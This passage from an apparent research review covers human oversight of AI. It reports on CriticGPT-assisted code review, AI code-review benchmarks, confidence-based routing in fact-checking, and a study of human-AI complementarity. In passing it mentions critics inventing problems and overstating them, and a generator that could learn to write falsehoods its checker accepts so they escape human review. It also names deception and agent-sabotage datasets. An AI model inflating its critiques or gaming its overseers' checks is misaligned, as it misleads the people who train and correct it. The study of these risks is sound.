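CriticGPT flagged the check as insecure. A file in a directory called "/safedir-private" would pass, because its path starts with the same characters. An attacker could also place a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, inside the permitted directory. The critique recommended a function that compares paths directory by directory, or some more robust method. That function fixes the first problem but not the second, because it doesn't check where a link leads.

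In the same critique, CriticGPT also criticised the program for opening files only for reading and for an error message that might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious these points were. A contractor reading the critique would have to recognise that one comment describes a real security hole and that the others matter much less.

### Contractors with and without the critic

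The human baseline came from the contractors who supplied ratings for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline an item, and did so 4% of the time, usually because it was broken or not in English.

Contractors in the assisted condition received a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones.

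According to McAleese and colleagues, unaided contractors did worse than the critics mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library and because some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

### Planted bugs and natural bugs

On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 80% of the time. The model critics caught roughly 70% to 80% of these bugs, an estimate read from a chart because McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in charts. Another chart shows unaided contractors catching far fewer. Even ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, beat the contractors.

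Contractors were supposed to discard any planted bug that a critic found three times out of three, which arguably made the test harder for the critics. But CriticGPT had trained on roughly 7,000 answers in which contractors had planted bugs the same way, so it had learned what planted bugs tend to look like.

Natural bugs come from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down with a clear explanation. A person had already found every one, so the set excludes bugs that people miss. The natural bugs were also less severe on average than the planted ones and easier to catch. The test therefore favors humans, and the critic's advantage was smaller.

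| Evaluator on natural bugs | How often raters preferred it to an unaided contractor | Nitpicks and invented problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided contractor | – | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | 60.4% | Between the two |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Most |

The margin of error on each percentage is a little over two points, so the assisted contractors and the critic are too close to separate. If anything, the critic alone was slightly ahead. (CriticGPT's critiques also beat those of prompted ChatGPT 62.7% of the time, which is why OpenAI's reports contain two different results of "63%".)

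Contractors assisted by the critic wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than the critic's own. The team therefore did not meet the strict definition of complementarity on this measure.

The contractors did reduce false alarms by deleting some of the critic's invented problems and nitpicks. CriticGPT could also raise fewer false alarms by writing shorter critiques, but it then missed more problems. McAleese and colleagues varied the length bonus and found that, for the same comprehensiveness, the teams raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone could at any setting. Whether that justifies nearly an hour of a contractor's time depends on how much false alarms harm the training data, which the study did not measure.

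Even after editing, the teams produced more false alarms than contractors working alone. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

Training on planted bugs had a side effect that McAleese and colleagues could see only because they also tested on natural bugs. On those, CriticGPT without the search step was less comprehensive than prompted ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted. The search restored much of the lost coverage.

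### Answers already rated "flawless"

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large share of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated answers that the first had rated flawless, without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

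The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover flawless answers in general. If the critic flagged half of all answers and contractors downgraded 24% of those, they would have downgraded 12% of the total, which is twice the 6% rate rather than four times that rate.

This experiment also had no planted errors, so nobody knows how many of the downgrades were right. A confident but mistaken critique may lead a contractor to lower a correct rating. Still, the first ratings were less reliable than the word "flawless" suggests, since a second contractor with no AI help rejected about one in seventeen of them.

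### Choosing the correct program

In RLHF, people usually choose between answers, and McAleese and colleagues tested this directly on competition programming problems. Automatic tests determined which programs counted as correct. From a large number of ChatGPT's attempts, they paired programs that passed with programs that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program in each pair without running it, and some also saw an AI critique of each program.

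The critiques did not significantly help the contractors, whose accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, with or without critiques. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled many attempts to find a convincing wrong program but only one critique of it. They used an early critic without the search step and did not test whether more computing power would have changed the result.

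This is weak evidence against assistance in general, but it concerns the step that matters most for training. A critique can mention a real bug and still leave the reader unsure which program is correct, especially if the critique of the correct program also lists problems. The benefits that McAleese and colleagues found elsewhere were in the quality of written reviews, not the accuracy of choices.

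### From better critiques to better models

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs gives better training labels and therefore a better generator. To test this, they would have had to train one model on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unaided ones, then compare the models' code, which they considered too expensive.

They also say the assumption might fail because a critic may introduce consistent biases into the labels. If all the contractors read the same critic, they may come to share its blind spots. A critic could therefore raise the average quality of the labels and still make the training signal easier to game.

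The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, so the comparison with them is relevant to OpenAI's training at the time, but it doesn't show that critics beat expert programmers. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), and each was within a single file, so nobody had to search a large project for a bug spread over several files.

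### Professional developers with a GPT-4 review

An independent experiment suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the critic. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience and planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs. Some issues were logic errors, but most concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

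Developers reviewed programs under three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review that they could edit, much as OpenAI's contractors did. In the third, they started from a review that listed exactly the planted issues, and were told that an AI had written it.

The median developer found 50% of the planted issues, both without help and with the GPT-4 review. GPT-4 had identified 42% of the issues on average, and developers added very few to its list. Those who received the perfect review usually reported every planted issue, so they followed good advice as readily as mediocre advice. Neither kind of review saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

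The GPT-4 review also narrowed the developers' attention. Across 24 reviews in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code, while developers with the GPT-4 review commented on 371. The aided developers reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after reviewers have submitted their own, which would keep the two sets of findings independent.

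The two studies may have had different outcomes because assisted reviewers mostly perform about as well as the list they start from. CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than the contractors did, so starting from its list helped them a lot. GPT-4's general review was no better than what experienced developers found on their own, and starting from it didn't improve their results. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the kind of issue planted.

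### What code reviewers catch in 2025 and 2026

CriticGPT dates from June 2024 and was based on GPT-4. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. Trębacz, the lead author, also worked on CriticGPT. OpenAI later built a reviewer that can read the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

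OpenAI also changed the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues value a finding by multiplying the damage it prevents by the chance that it is right. They then subtract the effort of checking it, and the harm of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the finding is wrong. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, a check takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. One with a 10% chance is worth 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should not report it. For checks during training, where no developer has to read the complaints, they prefer a more sensitive system.

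#### Bugs from real projects

Newer benchmarks use bugs from the history of software projects instead of planted ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bug that developers later fixed, traces it to the change that introduced it, and asks an AI to review that change. The best systems tested found only about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful.

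*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates with newer models. Its benchmark contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Half contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change went into the project, and half contain one that people discovered only later. The AI reviewer can explore the project, doesn't know that there is a bug, and returns a ranked list of findings. Three AI judges then decide whether any finding matches the known bug.

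The bug was among Claude Opus 5's first five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes.

The results of the two benchmarks are closer than they look. CR-Bench-v2 uses bugs that had slipped into the project, and Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models. One of them, GPT-5-mini, scored 33.7% at best on CR-Bench-v2. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, it caught 33.4% of the bugs that people discovered only later, while Opus 5 caught 64.2%. The difference between the headline figures therefore comes largely from the models and the mix of bugs.

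Results on companies' private code are lower. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two very large internal projects, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The delivery company DoorDash tested reviewers on 105 of its own cases, giving a critical bug eight times the weight of a minor one. Its production system, which combines two Claude models, caught 53.6% of the bugs by weight, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 alone.

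#### Why reviewers still miss bugs

Current AI reviewers usually find the right file but often miss the bug. Across the runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, the AI opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time and commented on that file 80.2% of the time, but identified the actual bug only 56.2% of the time. Sometimes the programmer's description of a change misled the models. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the code didn't do what the description and a code comment said it should, and every model approved it.

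Planted bugs remain useful for isolating such causes. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that violate professional rules not stated in the code. One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude reviewed it five times and each time defended the wrong values as the official ones, while Gemini caught the swap every time. No model noticed a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. In an earlier round, all five textbook programming errors were caught on every attempt.

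These tests are very small, with five bugs per round, and one person designed them to test a hypothesis. They also show how easy it is to leave clues to a planted bug. In one round, descriptions inside the code stated the correct rule, so the AI only had to notice that the code contradicted them. Zietsman replaced the descriptions and repeated the test. Larger collections of planted bugs need the same care. One example is Huryn's *Bug Hunt Bench*, which hides 105 bugs in two production codebases.

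#### The human score in the new benchmarks

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs, the best AI 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human score had to be 50% because they chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and bugs that reviewers had missed, so the apparently strong complementarity depends partly on that choice. They found similar numbers of both kinds before this selection, which makes the 50% figure less arbitrary. However, the benchmark includes only bugs that someone has already discovered.

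The combined figure follows from the same construction. Humans caught half of the bugs and the AI caught 64.2% of the other half, which gives 50 + 32.1 = 82.1%. This figure pools two separate lists of findings, with no penalty for false alarms. It doesn't show what a person would report after reading the AI's list. Developers who had such a list in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues looked at less of the code.

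## Fact-checking experiments that vary what the AI shows

The CriticGPT experiment gave reviewers a finished critique, so it could not separate the effect of the problems the critique listed from the effect of its arguments. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed different groups of raters different parts of the same AI fact-check, from search results alone to a full argument with a verdict, and compared the groups' accuracy. They also tested routing, which uses the AI's confidence to decide whether a person should judge an item.

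### The sentences, the raters and the AI fact-checker

The test set has 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judge whether each sentence, such as one about algae in green lakes, is accurate. Three people with special training in fact-checking had already rated each sentence, and their majority vote became the gold label.

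The raters being tested came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, gave them a short tutorial and let them search the web. Raters could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the analysis counted the last three as "inaccurate". It also counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake, which lowers the human scores a little but not the AI's, since the AI always gave a verdict.

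The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks by skilled raters. It works in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotations. A program checks that each one matches the search results word for word.
4. It explains, claim by claim, what the quotations show.
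5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

For example, one sentence described strawberries as a good source of vitamin C. The AI split this into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large share of what a person needs. It then found one page giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another listing 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries.

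To measure the AI's confidence, Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

### Routing by confidence

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 unaided raters averaged 75.1%, and taking the majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

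The AI's lead disappeared where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used the human vote on these 280. The gain from such a rule is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

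People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about one in seven, and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their judgments on those sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, so the team did better than either the people or the AI alone.

Routing works when the AI is less confident on items where it is less accurate, and people don't find those items as hard as the AI does. Both conditions held here, since the human raters' accuracy fell on the uncertain sentences, but much less than the AI's.

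Under this formula, the total would have reached only about 93.5% even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, because the AI made roughly 125 mistakes on sentences it didn't send to people. Agreement among 50 runs of one model measures how consistent the model is, and a model can consistently make the same mistake. In training, if a generator learned to write the kind of false sentence this AI confidently accepts, those sentences would never be sent to a person.

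Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off by looking at which thresholds did best on these same sentences, so the 1.6-point gain is probably slightly too high, as they acknowledge. Routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. Later waves also favoured thresholds between 62% and 72%, but they reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so they can't show how well the rule would work on new sentences.

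### Ten groups of raters

In the second wave, the researchers divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw some part of the AI's output:

- One group saw only the search queries and results.
- One group saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence level.
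- One group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This is a one-round version of debate, a method in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge.

Each display warned raters that the information could be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

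| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row. The 71.3% for unaided raters matches the first wave's majority vote by coincidence. A chart caption in the study gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but 67.3% is the figure that fits the split.

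#### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing assisted and unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. Under-reliance means getting a sentence wrong when the AI got it right. Raters who saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdict had the least under-reliance and the most over-reliance. Their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong. The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

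The evidence display avoided most of this loss. It raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong (the apparent 2.5-point gain there is too small to distinguish from noise). Readers still had to decide for themselves whether the quotations supported the sentence.

An AI that reaches a wrong verdict may still have found a good source and misread it, in which case a rater who sees only the source can do better than the AI. Jain and colleagues point out that their measure of over-reliance does not account for this, because it sorts sentences by the final verdict. The evidence display may therefore seem safe partly because some of the evidence was good even where the AI's verdict was wrong.

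Showing the AI's verdict without reasoning or a confidence level did not produce statistically significant over-reliance, but adding a confidence level did. Raters seem to have followed the AI most readily when they were shown some reason to trust its answer. The confidence levels on these items were never above 62%, which should have made raters more careful.

The search results and the opposed arguments did little to help raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored them. The opposed arguments were twice as long as the next-longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

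#### How solid the evidence result is

The gain from evidence is less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning. Nine displays were compared with one unaided group, so there were nine chances for a difference to look significant by luck. A strict correction for nine comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006. The drop in accuracy with reasoning and a wrong verdict (p < 0.001) would still be significant, but the evidence display's overall gain (p = 0.023) would not.

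Paying raters for accuracy also shrank the gain from showing them evidence. In a variant of the experiment, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. When offered the bonus, unaided raters scored 68.9% and raters with evidence scored 72.4%. The gap fell from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their over-reliance.

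None of the displays saved time. Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of help, and longest with the search results alone.

### Other experiments on evidence and explanations

The finding that passages are safer than explanations has some independent support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Some had only the document, some also had passages picked from it by a simple search method, and some had an AI-written explanation. Both aids made people faster. People with explanations relied more on the AI's answers and became worse at spotting wrong ones, while passages offered a good compromise between speed and accuracy on simple checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people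 who had no help.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw a claim with an AI's verdict and level of certainty, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the study, the explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

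The two results may be compatible. Everyone in that experiment saw the AI's verdict, so it tested what an explanation adds to a verdict. No one saw evidence without a verdict, the condition that worked best in the Google DeepMind study. The passages were also one click away, so raters could easily check a bad explanation. But raters in the DeepMind study who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had the evidence on the same screen and still over-relied on the AI.

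*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the DeepMind study, went beyond fact-checking. It looked at 122 items on which the AI was unsure, only 46 of which the AI got right. The more effective of two forms of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs still adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. With so few items, the comparison can detect only large effects.

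### Where the 91.3% comes from

In the study's headline result, routing reached 91.3% when the raters of the uncertain sentences had the evidence display and 89.3% when they worked unaided. Jain and colleagues present the difference as the benefit of combining assistance with routing.

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so the researchers ran an extra round with the evidence display. Its 264 raters averaged 75.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Putting 84.5% into the routing formula gives a total of about 91.2%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

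The 89.3%, however, comes from the first wave, when the raters were new to the task. The extra round was open to everyone who had taken part before. Its raters worked more slowly, at about 15 ratings an hour rather than 25, though their sentences were harder on average. The better accuracy could therefore come from the evidence, experience or extra time, and the statistical test of the two-point difference cannot separate these causes.

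The last wave gives a fairer comparison because the researchers ran an unaided group and three assisted groups at the same time. All figures in the table are based on majority votes.

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI (no routing) | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, extra round | 91.3% |
| Unaided raters, last wave | 90.3% |
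| Raters with evidence, last wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdict, last wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of these and the AI's confidence, last wave | 88.9% |

Evidence added 0.2 points in the last wave, or about four sentences. In the second wave, which also had an unaided group working alongside the assisted ones, evidence raised single raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences by 6 points, or about 0.9 points on the whole set. The benefit of evidence was therefore probably between zero and one point, depending on how practised the raters were, and the rest of the two-point difference had other causes.

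The last wave's votes combined about 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first, which may be why no group reached 91.3% again. This does not affect the comparison between groups in the last wave, because they all had the same number of ratings.

This objection does not rule out complementarity, because unaided raters and the AI together still scored 90.3%, clearly above the AI's 87.7% alone. But the data do not establish that showing people the AI's evidence contributed much to that gain.

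### Practice

Unaided raters improved from 75.1% on the full set in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they improved from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%. Showing raters the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered scores, to 70.0%.

In the second wave, raters who saw a nearly identical display had scored 69.8%, slightly above the unaided group. Raters who saw the AI's full argument therefore scored about 70% both times, while the unaided group improved and overtook them. This is what we would expect if the argument partly replaced the raters' own judgement, which would help weaker raters a little and make stronger ones less accurate.

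Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice on this task and on similar tasks for other teams. This is plausible, but they compared pools of raters instead of following individuals, so weaker raters may also have dropped out. Raters could search freely online, and some may have begun using chatbots of their own.

AI help might also speed up or slow down learning. If raters learn mainly by checking sentences themselves, assistance could slow them in developing the skill to work without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged news items in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged the items first alone and then after talking to an AI. Their accuracy before the AI's help was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first. The margin of error includes zero and no group went without the AI, so the study shows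 only that people's unaided accuracy did not visibly improve over four weeks of assistance.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, and people who struggle may ask more often, so the difference may overstate the harm from the help. A review in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also covers a study of school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help raised practice scores but lowered later unaided scores. A tutor designed to guide pupils largely avoided this loss. According to the review, none of these studies tested people's ability to verify new claims unaided after a delay.

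### Routing without assistance

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about routing and assistance, using a different AI and a much simpler display. The experiment used statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages, about 65% of them true. GPT-4o, without web access, gave the probability that each statement was true, and raters from Prolific saw only that number from the AI.

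The researchers first showed 1,501 people the AI's probability and measured their accuracy at each level. When the AI gave 50%, making its guess no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had copied its answer. The best rule was therefore to accept the AI's answer when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and let people decide the rest.

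The economists then tested this rule on about 2,000 new participants, which avoids choosing and testing a threshold on the same raters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaided people | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's number | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, with people unaided | 74.7% |
| Routing, with people seeing the AI's number | 74.9% |

Routing accounted for nearly all of the gain, and also showing people the AI's number added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. This is because an AI's opinion is most useful when the AI is confident, and routing has already taken the items it is confident about away from people. Shi and colleagues also found, across eight datasets, that routing removed most of the gain from assistance.

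These raters relied too little on the AI, whereas the DeepMind raters who saw the full argument relied on it too much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the raters' overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Evidently, a probability alone does little to change people's opinions, but several paragraphs of reasoning can change them. This experiment showed raters no sources, so it does not test the kind of help that worked best in the DeepMind study.

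#### A better AI leaves less to route

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search, which was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the gain over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the remaining uncertain statements are near the edge of the range, where people and the AI are about equally good.

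This is a calculated result that assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. Faulty gold labels also make the 0.4-point gain hard to interpret. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the label, they judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12, so faulty labels may account for more of the remaining "errors" than the AI's mistakes do.

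Uncertain cases can also go to a stronger AI instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap AI judge that returns only probabilities and passes its uncertain cases to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new comparisons, at 41% of the cost. The method weakened when the worse answer had a misleadingly attractive style and when there was no reference answer to check prose against. Sending those cases to a person makes sense only if people judge them better than the stronger AI does.

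### From crowd raters to experts

The DeepMind study can't show whether expert fact-checkers would beat its AI, because it treated the experts' majority verdict as the correct answer. It also did not test trained fact-checkers with and without the AI's help.

As the crowd became more skilled, unaided raters contributed more to routing, taking the total from 89.3% to 90.3%, and the evidence display contributed less. If that trend continued, experts would be more useful than crowd raters on the uncertain items and would need the AI's help less. But this extrapolates from two waves of amateurs, and the AI's help could improve too.

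Experts may also treat advice differently. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their study with earlier work on professional radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI and were not overconfident in themselves. Professionals may know their own ability better than amateurs do and trust outside advice less. A specialist might ignore a display that misleads a Prolific rater, but might also ignore one that would have helped.

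Judging single sentences leaves out much of an expert's work, because a sentence can be accurate while the answer around it omits an important fact or draws a conclusion that the facts don't support. The study also reports only accuracy, so it does not show whether evidence helped raters catch more false sentences or reject fewer true ones. These two kinds of error do different harm in training.

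AI assistance could help more on longer tasks. In the first wave, a rater needed less than two and a half minutes per sentence, and much of the work was a web search that the rater could do almost as well as the AI. A specialist with a 30-page report has more to gain from a tool that finds the relevant passages, but also more to lose if the tool misses one. For complex checks, *To Believe or Not To Believe* suggests directing people to the whole source document, which may lead to higher accuracy than selected passages.

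## One rating experiment across eight datasets

The fact-checking experiments tested one kind of judgement, whether a single sentence is accurate. In the summer of 2026, Shi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on much more varied material. They collected answers from unaided people, AI-assisted people and AI models on the same 3,957 items, from eight datasets chosen for their relevance to AI safety. This let them count how often people were right where the AI was wrong, and how many of those cases people still got right when they could see the AI's suggestions.

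### The items, the raters and the models

| Dataset | What the evaluator has to decide | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four proposed answers to a question about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies is better | 800 |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 464 |
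| BBEH-Safety | Puzzles about logic, causes, pronouns and humour | 300 |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that take several look-ups | 300 |
| Difference Awareness | When law or medicine treats groups of people differently | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously during a routine task | 106 |

Three people rated each of the 3,957 items in each of three conditions, one without help and two with different kinds of AI help. The 35,613 judgements came from 416 Prolific raters with experience of AI-related tasks. For each item and condition, the most common of the three answers counted as the committee's answer.

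The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each answered every item five times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. Neither was among the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty datasets and kept only those whose labels were at least 90% accurate and on which a trial model scored below 70%. They rejected several because models already scored around 96%. They needed some filter like this because people can't correct an AI that makes no mistakes. But the results probably overstate how often people could correct the same models in ordinary use. If an AI is right on 96% of items, people can correct it on at most 4%.

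### Two kinds of help

In one assisted condition, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose the final answer. The alternatives were meant to help raters notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. To discourage raters from copying that answer, the display showed the candidates in random order and left out Sonnet's confidence.

In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, as follows.

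1. Gemini states the aim of the task, divides it into subtasks and explains why each one matters.
2. It answers each subtask several times to gauge its confidence.
3. The rater sees the confident answers already filled in, can change them, and answers the remaining subtasks.
4. Gemini either splits the unresolved subtasks further or combines everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

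The researchers lacked the resources to test both kinds of help with both models, so a difference between the two conditions could come from the kind of help or from the model.

### Useful corrections and the ideal router

Two groups of items matter when someone wants to combine human and AI answers. Shi and colleagues call their shares the opportunity, Ω, and the risk, R:

Ω = P(human right and AI wrong)

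R = P(human wrong and AI right)

Ω is the share of useful corrections. R is the share of items on which taking the human's answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An ideal router picks a right answer whenever either side has one, so

ideal score = P(AI right) + Ω.

Its gain over the better of the two sources is the smaller of Ω and R. No real router can reliably reach this score, because that would require knowing which answer is right, but the score is the upper limit for any routing rule.

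Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and the unaided committees on 62.5%. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Choosing the correct judgment whenever either was right would therefore give a score of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

Another measure is how accurate people are on the items the AI gets wrong:

P(human right, given AI wrong) = Ω / P(AI wrong).

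Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so this is 12.7 / 34.7, or about 37% (36.7% from the unrounded figures).

Ω also depends on how much the errors overlap. If the two sides had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13.0% of items. In fact both were wrong on 22.0%. The excess of nine points measures the overlap, and it comes straight off the useful corrections:

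Ω = P(human right) × P(AI wrong) − excess = 21.7 − 9.0 = 12.7%.

Gemini, a second AI, shared even more of Sonnet's mistakes than the committees did. On the 3,163 items that the researchers held back for testing, Gemini was about as accurate as the committees (64.9% against 64.6%), but an ideal router between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for one between Sonnet and the committees. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

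#### Corrections by luck

Some of these corrections happen by chance. If a person and an AI both answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the person will be right and the AI wrong a quarter of the time, and an ideal router would score 75%.

Attune comes close to this. On its held-out pairs, the committees agreed with the original user's choice 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The ideal score was still 70.4%, because the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 17% of the pairs. At that rate, Attune would supply about 136 of the roughly 500 useful corrections in the whole experiment. Raters also judged without the earlier conversation, which the original user had seen.

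Another 96 corrections came from CulturalBench questions on which Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true. Of the 1,227 questions, 1,141 have exactly one true answer, so people who assumed there was only one would often have been right without knowing anything about the culture.

The human contribution is more convincing on SafeAgentBench, where the committees scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%. Among tasks that named the objects and actions involved, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted, though Sonnet was better at recognising safe tasks.

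### How assistance removed corrections
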